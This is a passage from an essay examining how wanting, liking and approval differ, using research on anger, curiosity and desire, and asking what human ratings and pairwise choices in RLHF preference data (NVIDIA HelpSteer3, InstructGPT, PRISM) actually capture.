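The first of two main objections is that anger often mixes approach with avoidance. People who are more sensitive to threat and punishment also tend to report more anger. When participants prepared for a situation in which showing anger would be inappropriate, those who felt angrier had relatively more activity on the right side of the brain, which researchers link to withdrawal. They also felt anxious, which may explain the activity on that side. Harmon-Jones and colleagues accept that anger sometimes goes with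 withdrawal and say that research has not yet established when.

The other objection concerns EEG itself. In *Issues in localization of brain function*, Miller, Crocker and colleagues (2013) argue that alpha is a poor measure of how active a region is, because it also helps distant regions communicate. Older studies also used too few electrodes to show which part of a frontal lobe a signal came from. Brain scans, which locate activity more precisely, have found separate areas of the left frontal lobe linked to positive words, to worry and to a person's general tendency to approach. A left–right comparison combines these areas. This weakens the EEG evidence about anger but supports the broader distinction between positive valence and approach, since the two were linked to different areas.

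Some of the evidence comes from studies of time perception rather than EEG. *How Does Emotion Influence Time Perception?* (Gable, Wilhelm and Poole, 2022) describes experiments in which participants wrote about a time when anger or sadness either made them want to act or left them inactive. Time seemed to pass faster for those who had recalled wanting to act. It also seemed to pass faster for people looking at pictures of desserts if they expected to eat some afterwards. So if a late-night chatbot user feels that the evening passed quickly, that doesn't necessarily mean she enjoyed it.

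Gable's own group ran these experiments, and studies that showed people angry faces have given mixed results. According to the review, physical arousal might also explain part of the effect. Still, the evidence from the attacking rats, the photographs and the recalled episodes suggests that an unpleasant state can motivate approach.

### Choosing something unpleasant

An angry person may still be pursuing something pleasant, such as chocolate stuck in a vending machine. Curiosity is harder than anger to explain if people approach only what they expect to enjoy.

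*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) tested whether people would risk pain just to resolve uncertainty. Students were left alone with a pile of pens, supposedly from an earlier experiment, half of which gave an electric shock when clicked. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* reports that 27 students knew which pens would shock them, while another 27 knew only that some would. The second group clicked more pens and received more shocks. In a comparison reported in Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*, participants clicked 42% of the pens whose effect was uncertain and 14% of those whose effect they knew.

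Boredom doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because the students who knew what each pen did were presumably just as bored. It might explain why students left in a room with pens clicked any of them. The effect also appeared with unpleasant sounds. Pacific Standard's *Aren't You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* describes that experiment, in which 53 students faced 48 on-screen buttons labelled "nails" (fingernails on a chalkboard), "water" or "?".

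Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* reports that people who acted on their curiosity to resolve the uncertainty felt worse than those who had faced none. Participants who were asked to predict how they would feel about their choice clicked fewer pens and felt happier, according to Medical Xpress (2016). Asking for a prediction should have changed little if participants had already been choosing by how pleasant they expected the outcome to be, so many of them apparently clicked without predicting how they would feel.

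Oosterwijk (2017), in *Choosing the negative*, studied curiosity about death, violence and harm. In the first two of her three studies, students in Amsterdam saw two small pictures for two seconds, then chose one to see at full size for four seconds. The negative pictures showed violence or death in a social scene, close-ups of injured bodies, or animals such as sharks and snakes. The second study matched each negative picture with a neutral or pleasant one of similar content. The third used written descriptions instead of small pictures, so a student might choose between "firemen carry a dead woman" and "friends carry a smiling friend". The table gives the percentage of choices in which students picked the negative picture.

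| Negative picture | Study 1: over neutral | Study 2: over neutral | Study 2: over pleasant | Study 3: over neutral | Study 3: over pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scene | 62% | 58% | 43% | 67% | 47% |
| Injured body | 43% | 36% | 35% | 35% | 32% |
| Animal | 35% | 39% | 30% | not tested | not tested |

Students preferred only the social scenes to neutral pictures, and that preference disappeared when the alternative was pleasant. The 58% and 43% in the second study were also not significant after correction for the number of tests. But about a third of the time, students still opened the gory close-ups instead of looking at a relaxed arm or a pregnant belly.

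Students who chose negative pictures more often generally rated them as more interesting. In the first study, their choices weren't clearly related to how negative or intense they found the pictures. They rated the pictures after choosing, so choosing a picture may have made it seem more interesting. Oosterwijk didn't ask how much they enjoyed looking, but she cites earlier research in which people found disturbing art both unpleasant and interesting. The students had to open one picture each time, so the studies don't show how many would have looked for such pictures on their own.

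Choices also show only part of what a person feels. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, a later brain-imaging study, points out that people can be curious about something horrible and decide not to look. A record of what they opened would not show that curiosity.

### Bad news and clicks

Headline tests show a similar but smaller effect on a much larger scale. Upworthy, a website known for clickbait, randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these trials, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. Every headline in a trial led to the same story, so a preference for one story over another could not explain the differences in clicks.

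For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are proportional, so one negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%. That difference matters to a website with millions of readers, but we can infer almost nothing from it about why any one person clicked.

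The type of negative word also mattered. Sad words raised the click rate, while fearful words, like joyful ones, lowered it. Angry words had no clear effect, although the researchers had predicted that both anger and fear would attract clicks. Anger may motivate people to approach what angers them, but an angry word in a headline won't necessarily attract readers.

There was also a problem with the data. The Upworthy Research Archive (2024) reports that a scholar noticed some experiments had shown competing headlines to unequal numbers of people, which can happen when the assignment isn't truly random. A *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* (2024) concluded that tests from one period were not fully randomised but that the rest of the data was unaffected. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original results, then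 used two large language models to judge headlines by their meaning instead of counting words. Negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive ones no longer reduced them, so the finding about negativity is better supported than the one about positivity.

Robertson and colleagues make no claim about how readers felt. Someone might click on a "heartbreaking" story out of sympathy, or because she enjoys sad stories. The trials show that negative words can increase approach, but not that readers disliked what they found. Hsee and Ruan provide better evidence that people approach what they dislike, because they also recorded how participants felt.

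### When approach is wanting

People may sometimes approach a thing because a cue attracts them, as the lever attracted some of the rats. Researchers call those rats sign-trackers and the ones that ran to the food dish goal-trackers. Both kinds learn that the lever predicts food. If people sign-track too, a phone's notification badge might attract someone who has little interest in the message.

Testing this in people is difficult, partly because adults have learned not to touch what isn't theirs. Heck, Durieux and colleagues (2024), in *Implementations of sign- and goal-tracking behavior in humans*, found 48 studies of sign-tracking or something close to it, but only eight in which people could physically approach a cue and a reward. Many of the others measured how strongly a cue for a reward captured attention, often by tracking eye movements. These studies are relevant because wanting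 involves attention as well as action, but looking at a cue is weaker evidence of wanting than physically approaching it.

Four of the eight physical studies date from the 1970s and 1980s, and only one of those clearly found the kind of response seen in animals. Two of the four used a "clown box" that gave children rewards through its mouth. More recent studies had more success. In one, with 50 young adults, 20% were sign-trackers, 12% were goal-trackers and 68% were in between. In two studies of children, so few were goal-trackers, who go to the place where the reward will appear, that the researchers compared sign-trackers with everyone else. Sign-tracking rats tend to be impulsive, but only two of the four recent human studies found the same link. People probably do sign-track, but researchers haven't settled on a good way to measure it.

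Curiosity may also be a form of wanting. Oosterwijk cites the suggestion that morbid curiosity involves wanting rather than liking, and a button marked "?" looks like a cue that attracts people in itself. But the student who clicks a mystery pen wants to know what it does, not to get a shock. Recording her click as a preference for shocks would misidentify what attracted her.

People can also approach something out of duty, without feeling drawn to it. A father who gets up at three in the morning to a crying baby may want only to stay in bed. Harmon-Jones and colleagues describe a related pattern in guilt. People who learned that they had violated a standard first showed signs of withdrawal, then signs of approach when they later had a chance to put things right.

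One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would make the person stop. The father can go back to bed when the baby settles. Curiosity should fade once the person has an answer, and anger once the obstacle is gone. An urge triggered by a cue should weaken when the cue is out of sight, as it did for the children who found it easier to wait when they couldn't see the marshmallow. A user who sends a chatbot ten messages about the same broken spreadsheet will probably stop when the spreadsheet works, but nobody could learn that from the number of messages alone.

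### Disowning a desire

Approaching a thing is different from approving of it, because a person may do either without the other.

In his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who has two first-order desires, one to take the drug and one to refrain. The addict also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him to act, a kind of second-order desire that Frankfurt called a second-order volition. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire of his own, but not the one he wants to act on. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton" addict, who has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

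Not every second-order desire is a form of approval. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better, but doesn't want to act on it. Similarly, if a chatbot user said yes when asked whether she would like to want more of a certain kind of reply, she might be expressing approval, or only curiosity about what wanting it would be like.

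Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) drew the distinction between valuing something, which means judging it good or worth doing, and being motivated to do it, rather than between layers of desire. One of his examples is a squash player who, while losing badly, wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. The player has a strong impulse to approach, but he places no value on hitting his opponent, not even a small value that the harm outweighs.

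On Watson's account, the unwilling addict thinks it would be better to abstain, but his motivation doesn't follow his judgement. This account is closer than Frankfurt's to how people usually evaluate things. Someone deciding whether to visit her grandmother asks whether the visit is worth making, and seldom asks which of her desires she wants to act on.

Watson later acknowledged, in a 1987 paper, that someone can throw himself into doing something because it is fun or thrilling, while thinking that something else would be better. The late-night user might think that an early night would be wiser, yet stay up without regret and resent anyone who called her a victim of the chatbot. She would still be acting against her judgement, but she would not be an unwilling addict.

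### How often do people want to feel differently?

Psychologists have measured something close to Frankfurt's second-order desires. In *Wanting other attitudes*, DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014) asked 133 Stanford students how positive they felt about exercise and whether they would like to feel differently. Half said they would, and 65 of those 67 students wanted to feel more positive, although the average attitude was already 7.55 out of 9.

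In a second study, 105 students reported their attitudes to ten topics, including abortion, the Iraq war, the shop chain Walmart and themselves. For each topic, they gave the attitude they had, the one they would ideally like to have and the one they thought they ought to have. The average of the last two, taken as the desired attitude, differed from the actual attitude in 52.7% of cases, ranging from 39% for exercise to 67% for the self. Among students whose actual and desired attitudes to Walmart differed, about 70% wanted to feel more negative about it.

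Most of these gaps were small, averaging about one point on a nine-point scale when students with no gap are counted as zero. In 62% of the cases with a gap, the student wanted to feel more or less strongly but stay on the same side of neutral. The questionnaire in the first study also included the statement that "even small differences are important", which may have led participants to report gaps they wouldn't otherwise have noticed.

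Students with larger gaps between how much they liked something and how much they wanted to like it felt more torn about it, even after the researchers accounted for how mixed their positive and negative reactions were. So someone can feel conflicted about a thing she likes, even if she sees little wrong with it, because she wishes she liked it less.

The link to behaviour is less certain. In a fifth study, people's attitudes predicted their intentions less well when their gaps were larger, but people don't always do what they intend. The gap in that study no longer predicted how torn people felt once the analysis controlled for how positive their attitudes were (p = 0.60). These studies also measured general attitudes, which are closer to liking or approval than to wanting triggered by a cue.

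In *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues studied conflicts between desires and goals as they happened. They gave 205 adults beepers for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. Participants reported how strong each desire was, whether it conflicted with their other goals and whether they resisted it. Most desires caused little conflict. When a desire did conflict with another goal, people tended to try to resist it but often failed.

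Together, these studies suggest that people often wish they felt a little differently, but are much less often in the unwilling addict's position. People can also have a desire that conflicts with another goal without disapproving of the desire. A woman who wants a nap but has to finish a report may see nothing wrong with napping.

### Is approval only one more desire?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that approval is just another desire. On this view, the unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to be free of it, and we call the second desire "approval" because that word sounds more respectable. The theory that desires are dispositions to act supports the sceptic, since someone who approves of abstinence is usually disposed, at least weakly, to abstain. Moors's account of conflicting goals also supports this view.

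Watson made a similar argument against Frankfurt. If a second-order desire is only another desire, it is unclear why it should represent what the addict really wants better than the craving does. The addict might also have a third-order desire to stop wanting to be free of the drug, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. Watson thought this was arbitrary, which is one reason he based his own account on value judgements.

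One reply to the sceptic is that approval doesn't change the way craving does. After a cigarette, a smoker may not crave another for an hour, but she still thinks she should quit, and giving in doesn't show her that smoking was right. This separates approval from wanting in the neuroscientists' sense, but not from deliberate desire, because her wish to be healthy in twenty years also persists after the cigarette.

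Deliberate desires that people condemn are better evidence. A man can plan revenge for months while believing that it would be wrong, and his desire is neither a sudden impulse nor a response to a cue. People also approve of things they can do nothing about, such as a stranger's honesty a century ago. The sceptic could call this a general desire for people to be honest, but "desire" would then cover almost any favourable attitude, and we would need a new word for what the man planning revenge has.

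Approval may often involve a desire, but it also involves a standard. If someone says that a response is good, we can ask why, and she may take back her judgement if she finds an error in it. If she says that she craves a cigarette, learning that her reasons are bad won't make the craving a mistake. For feedback, whether approving is the same as wanting matters less than whether the two can rank things differently. A reader may judge a careful explanation better than a witty one and still feel more drawn to the witty one, and a single ranking can't represent both the judgement and the attraction.

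### Approving and wanting to be approved of

People can also easily confuse approval with the desire for others to think well of them. A student may tell her teacher that she loved a poem that bored her, because she wants the teacher to approve of her. Similarly, a person rating chatbot replies could choose the more respectful one because she thinks the researchers would expect a decent person to choose it.

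This may help explain why what people share differs from what they read. Robertson and colleagues note that earlier research had linked anger and fear to sharing, whereas in their own data fearful words reduced clicks and angry words had no clear effect. They suggest that reading is private, while people share partly to protect their reputation or to show which group they belong to. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't compare what the same people read and shared. It is plausible, though, since people can show others whose side they are on by sharing an angry post, but not by clicking on one in private.

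Reaction-time tests give people little chance to manage the impression they make, but they predict behaviour poorly. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, report that scores on implicit association tests had an average correlation with behaviour of only 0.27 in one meta-analysis and 0.14 in another. Adding the scores to self-reports explained only another 1–5% of the variation in behaviour. This may be because the tests usually measure liking, while behaviour may depend more on wanting.

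Other people's opinions can also influence what someone sincerely approves of. In a fourth study, DeMarree and colleagues asked 90 Americans what they thought about a tax on junk food. They then told some participants that people who shared their opinion tended to have admirable qualities, and told the others that people with a different opinion tended to have them. This feedback was meant to change which opinion participants would like to have, and it contained no new argument about the tax.

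Someone who comes to value an opinion in this way isn't necessarily flattering anyone. A teenager may start running because her friends admire runners, and ten years later think running is good for her and wish she did more of it. Keeping her answers about running private would remove a reason to exaggerate, but it wouldn't separate her approval from her friends' influence, because by then she would give the same answer either way.

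## What do ratings and side-by-side choices capture?

People who are paid to rate chatbots also judge by someone else's standard, but theirs is written down in a guide that defines a good response. The responses they approve of at work may therefore differ from the ones they would choose at home.

### What a paid rater does

Lambert describes collecting preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. The chip company NVIDIA is an exception. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the company's guidelines along with more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, so the annotators judged answers to questions that someone else had asked, sometimes more than a year earlier.

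Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. The annotator first checks whether she must skip the task, for example because the user wants medical, legal or financial advice. She then scores each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. She may search the web to check facts, but she may not use a chatbot. Finally, she picks the better response and marks it as slightly better, better or much better. She must justify her choice in a sentence or two, without phrases such as "I think that".

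NVIDIA wants annotators to base their choice on helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity should usually make no difference. If two responses seem equally good, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter one, even if they love long, chatty answers. NVIDIA allows for personal taste mainly when the responses are otherwise close.

Annotators who follow these guidelines mostly express approval by a given standard. They don't have to say whether they enjoyed the response, felt drawn to read on or would like another one, and they may not share the standard. A barbecue judge can pick the winner under the contest's rules even if she dislikes smoked meat. Her verdict is approval in the full sense only if she also thinks the rules are right.

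OpenAI took a similar approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers considered whether each response was helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI had them put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. A labeller could therefore choose one response in training and the other in evaluation, even if her opinion of both stayed the same.

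OpenAI also selected labellers partly by how often their rankings agreed with its researchers' rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75%. For borderline cases, however, it suggested that labellers ask which response they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them. That question is closer to desire, although the labeller has to imagine having the user's problem.

### Several criteria, one label

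NVIDIA's annotators give ten scores before they choose between two responses. Wang and colleagues train a reward model on these choices, recording each as a number from −3 to 3. Three to five people judge each pair, and the researchers average the three verdicts that agree most and round the result. They discard a pair if even those three differ by more than two points, which they take as a sign that the task was too subjective or that someone missed something. They also leave out pairs that average to zero when they train the reward model.

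A response that wins because it is correct can get the same +2 as one that wins because it is clear. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, describes a similar reduction of several judgments to a single ranking. Annotators score responses on three dimensions, then compare any that tie.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, make this objection to InstructGPT, whose developers combined helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness into one reward signal. They add that a comparison doesn't let people separate what they personally prefer from what they think is good for the public. For example, a man might enjoy a chatbot that swears at him but think it shouldn't swear at everybody. He could honestly pick either a response that swears or one that doesn't, and nobody who sees his choice will know whether he picked what he enjoys or what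 he thinks is good for the public.

After filtering, NVIDIA's annotators agreed closely, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Some of that agreement comes from the filtering, which removed the verdicts that differed most from the others. It may also have removed many cases where annotators were expressing their own tastes. High agreement is therefore better evidence that annotators applied the same standard than that they wanted the same thing.

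The written justifications support this. About half contained words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and about half contained words related to clarity. Nearly a third mentioned length or detail, which were supposed to matter only rarely. But that figure includes "thorough" and "comprehensive", which may just mean that a response covered everything. The researchers didn't search for words about enjoyment, so their counts don't show how often annotators mentioned it.

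### Rating an answer to your own question

The owner of the rug, by contrast, knows that her guests arrive in an hour and that she has no vinegar, so she can judge whether the answer suits her without imagining anyone else's needs. But she may not know whether the advice is correct, and nobody has told her to check. If she rates it before she treats the stain, she can only predict how useful it will be, like someone predicting from a picture of chocolate how much they'll enjoy eating it. Her relief at getting an answer may also raise the score.

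Users have standards too, but theirs are less uniform than an annotator's. PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023, covers 1,500 people from 75 countries who described how they thought AI should behave, then talked to several chatbots and rated the responses. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read the descriptions and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while most other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and others wanted the chatbot to share unpopular views. Many wanted a chatbot to do one thing by default and another on request, a preference they couldn't express by choosing between two responses.

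It is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. Lambert credits this question to a concern of the AI researcher John Schulman. If the rug's owner has written that she is sure salt will work, she may be pleased to read that she is right. A separate rater has no stake in whether she is right, so might give less credit to sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement). But a separate rater can't easily take over in the middle of a live conversation.

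When people choose a response at every turn, the conversation usually continues from the one they chose. Their choice affects what they read next, so they might pick the response that makes them most eager to go on. An annotator who compares finished responses gets the next pair whichever one she picks. Wanting therefore has little opportunity to influence her choices, which is a reason to treat them as poor evidence of wanting.

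### What else gets into the answer

Giving annotators a standard doesn't stop their enjoyment from affecting their judgments, and sometimes it should affect them. If a prompt asks for a funny story, the annotator's own laughter is good evidence that the story is funny, so approval depends on liking. But if the prompt asks for help with a broken formula, an annotator may rate a response too highly because it includes a joke. In a small survey by OpenAI, 18 of 19 labellers said that they found the task enjoyable and engaging, but this was about the work as a whole and doesn't show whether they chose the responses they enjoyed.

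Style also influences feedback. Lambert lists several known biases, including preferences for wordy responses and certain formatting, and a tendency to judge a response by its opening words. The evidence on length is mixed. In the human choices collected for *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), the winning and losing responses were about equally long on average, but in PRISM, people gave longer responses markedly higher ratings.

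An annotator may also want to satisfy whoever set the task, since she is paid for work that someone else will check. This could explain why, in NVIDIA's data, annotators managed by the contractor Scale AI tended to call a response "better", while those managed by another contractor, Translated, more often said "slightly better" and their averaged verdicts clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts. But Translated handled the non-English prompts, which may have been easier, so the responses its annotators compared may have differed less.

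A rater's condition could also affect their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that hours of distressing work might gradually change which responses people choose. They propose a way to audit data for this change but don't show that it happens.

### When choosing and scoring disagree

People may favour a different option depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between two things or to put a value on each. Psychologists have known this since the work of Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic around 1970. A preference reversal occurs when someone favours one option under one method and the other under an equivalent method. This wouldn't happen if people had a fixed preference between the two.

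In *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024) used pairs of bets. One pair was a 29 in 30 chance of winning €8 and a 10 in 30 chance of winning €24, which have similar average winnings (€7.73 and €8). In experiments like this, many people choose the safer bet but put a higher cash value on the riskier one.

One explanation for reversals is that people compare the bets when they choose, but value each bet on its own. If so, reminding them of the other bet should reduce reversals. López-Pérez and Spiegelman had some participants draw each bet and keep the drawings beside them as they worked. These participants reversed more often than those who kept no record, and 19% of the record-keepers' answers showed the usual reversal. Whether people choose or name an amount seems to matter even when they have the same information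 in front of them.

Other reversals do depend on what people can compare. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a registered replication of an older experiment, people rated two candidates either separately or together. The ratings differed by about half a standard deviation when each person saw only one candidate, but hardly at all when people saw both, so this was not a full reversal. Asking for a moral judgement instead of a preference doesn't remove the problem. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* extends the idea to judgements of how ethical a treatment is, which are much closer to approval than judgements about bets are.

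Bansal and colleagues found a similar mismatch with chatbot responses. They had people score single responses from 1 to 7, and separately had people choose between pairs of the same responses or call them equal. The scores and choices implied different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. Many of these mismatches needn't be reversals, because a pair with equal scores counted as a disagreement if someone had chosen a winner. Even when people answered the same question, one annotator's choices matched the majority view of three others only about 63% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. Still, 58% disagreement is a poor match, since completely unrelated results would have differed 67% of the time if each outcome were equally likely.

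Bansal and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that people gave higher scores to responses packed with information, but favoured accuracy when they compared two responses. This may be because an error is easier to notice beside a response that doesn't contain it. For example, a reader might give six out of seven to a detailed biography with the wrong birth year, but when she sees a different year in a shorter biography, she looks it up and rejects the detailed one.

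The form of the question also affected which system seemed better. The researchers used feedback from GPT-3.5, which was as inconsistent as people, to build one system from choices and another from scores. When people compared responses directly, the choice-based system beat the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the score-based one beat it by 5.3. That advantage disappeared when people scored responses one at a time, with gains of 4 and 5 points respectively.

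It isn't clear which method better reflects what users care about. Scoring responses separately is closer to normal use, since users normally see one response at a time. But a user who discovered a wrong birth year in her essay would probably agree with the people who compared the responses.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Calling these results reversals assumes that people prefer something, even if the question influences what it is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question that assumption. They draw on research dating back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often answered political questions quite differently when asked again later. Many seemed to have had no opinion and to have answered because someone asked.

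Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and sorted them into the following four kinds.

| Kind of response | What it means | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no real preference | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
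| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot, from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rating reflects a confused or careless reading | A response that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may not be settled | Agreement with a moral judgement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

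The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so 57% isn't the share of non-attitudes among all PRISM ratings. They also classified responses partly by content, calling a response a non-attitude when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. Unsurprisingly, all the inconsistent ratings of generic content ended up in that category, but a person who scored the greeting 10 might have been bored with greetings that day.

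They also tested whether wording affected the ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts each contained one request worded in two ways. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version.

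Less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, so the inconsistencies didn't simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers also report that this filtering moved mean ratings by 13.2 points, but their detailed analysis gives 13.2 as the difference between annotators above and below the median for inconsistency. If the two groups were equally large, removing one would move the overall mean by about half as much.

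The stricter ratings aren't necessarily the true ones. An annotator who gives nearly every prompt 95 or more can't give two prompts ratings 15 points apart, so she will look both strict and consistent. Some verdicts would also flip if the researchers removed people at random, particularly where the vote was close. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce better reward models.

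They argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. They also concede that many ratings are probably sound, especially when one response is clearly better than the other. For example, if one response explains how to remove wine from a wool rug and the other recommends bleach, which damages wool, a person can have a stable preference for the first without settled views on rug care.

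*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some support to that concession. Participants chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. When ten of them repeated their choices three days later, they favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less reliable, so the researchers used only strong ones to test their models.

But an annotator can answer consistently without expressing a personal preference. NVIDIA's rule that the shorter response wins a tie would make her more consistent without making her like short responses. Consistency also doesn't show what an annotator means by "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can apply their own meaning consistently.

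### What people say matters and what they reward

People's real preferences can also differ from the ones they describe. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the two in PRISM. Participants first rated how important seven attributes were to them, including factuality, creativity, safety and helpfulness. They then typically had six conversations. In each, up to four models answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant scored each response from 1 to 100. The analysis covered 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

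Length had the strongest influence on scores, although the researchers hadn't asked about it in the survey. Among responses to the same prompt, one that was a standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after the researchers accounted for the model, the order of the responses and eleven other features. Per standard deviation, lists and headings raised scores by 1.93 points, and refusal and disclaimer language lowered scores by 2.14 points. Cautious phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

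A longer answer may contain more substance, so choosing it doesn't necessarily mean that people reward padding while saying they value substance. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual, but the study can't show whether they were right.

The researchers mainly asked whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more. The answer depended on how they measured the attribute. They tried three methods, shown here for factuality. The last column shows how many more rating points a one-standard-deviation increase in an attribute earned from someone who gave it one standard deviation higher priority, averaged across all seven attributes.

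| How they measured the attribute | Example for factuality | Extra points |
|---|---|---|
| A single feature of the text | How many numbers and capitalised words the response contains | 0.00 |
| A combination of twelve features | Features weighted by how well they predict whether people find a response factual | 0.33 |
| Other people's impressions of the model | How factual other participants found that model's responses | 0.85 |

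Stated priorities seemed useless under the first measure, but someone who values facts needn't value capital letters. Under the third, people who prioritised an attribute did favour the models that others thought were good at it, without having seen those opinions. This wasn't just a preference for good models, because the effect fell to about zero when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute, from 0.93 with the correct pairing (when they tested this measure alone).

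So the match improved when the measure came closer to what people perceive. Part of the improvement may also have come from averaging many people's impressions, which removes noise. But 0.85 points is small on a 100-point scale, and much smaller than the effect of length.

People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. Their general priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict how much weight they gave length. A program found the requests by matching phrases and missed about four in five of them, so the link is probably imprecise.

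Participants also said why they chose their favourite response. Their reasons closely matched how well they thought it did on the corresponding attribute, but had little to do with the features the researchers measured. Someone who says he chose a response because it was factual may be reporting his impression correctly without knowing that the response's length helped create that impression. His judgement is still approval, since he would presumably withdraw it if he learned the facts were wrong.

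### Judging a decision or its outcome

Someone comparing two responses, or two pieces of behaviour, might be judging how pleasant the results are or how sensible the choices were. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using a simpler setting than conversation, in which a computer-controlled agent moves around a grid.

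Developers in this area usually show people two short segments of behaviour and assume that they prefer the one with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. An agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps that don't help. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the assumption implies that people will be indifferent, but most would surely prefer the first.

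The researchers propose that people choose by regret, which here means how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When the results of each action are certain, the regret of a segment is:

regret = V(start) − (total reward + V(end))

V is the total reward an agent could still collect from a given position if it acted perfectly. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and both segments start five steps from the goal, so V(start) is −5. The first agent walks two steps toward the goal and ends three steps away, so V(end) is −3 and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second walks two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps from it, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The researchers put the difference in regret into the same logistic formula that the Bradley–Terry model uses for scores. For a difference of 4, the formula predicts that people will choose the segment that moves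 toward the goal about 98% of the time.

In another of their examples, one car is speeding toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. A second car has avoided a serious crash by scraping along a wall, and has lost some reward for the scrape. The first car has the higher total reward even though its driver is worse.

To test the idea, they taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid with different road costs, coins and sheep to avoid. Fifty people then gave 1,812 preferences between pairs of driving segments. The researchers scored each model's predictions of these choices with a loss, where lower is better. The regret model had a loss of 0.57 and the total reward model had 0.62, while guessing would have scored 0.69. These losses mean that the regret model gave the choices people actually made a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for total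 reward and 50% for guessing. The regret model fits better, but it leaves much of what people chose unexplained.

The participants had also learned that the van's purpose was to make as much money as possible, and the researchers excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. Like paid annotators, they were applying a standard given to them, and the researchers didn't ask whether they enjoyed watching the van.

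The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether people were judging decisions or outcomes. Every action on the grid had a guaranteed result, so a good decision always led to a good position. People who seemed to reward good decisions may have been rewarding the position the van would reach. Decisions and outcomes can differin quality when results are uncertain. For example, buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even for the person who wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or task design can influence which they judge.

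Ratings of advice have the same ambiguity. If the rug's owner gives a response five stars as soon as she reads it, she may be approving of sensible advice, and she can stand by that rating even if the stain turns out to be permanent. If she rates it the next morning and sees a pink patch on the wool, she may give it one star because the stain is still there, even if she still thinks the advice was sensible.

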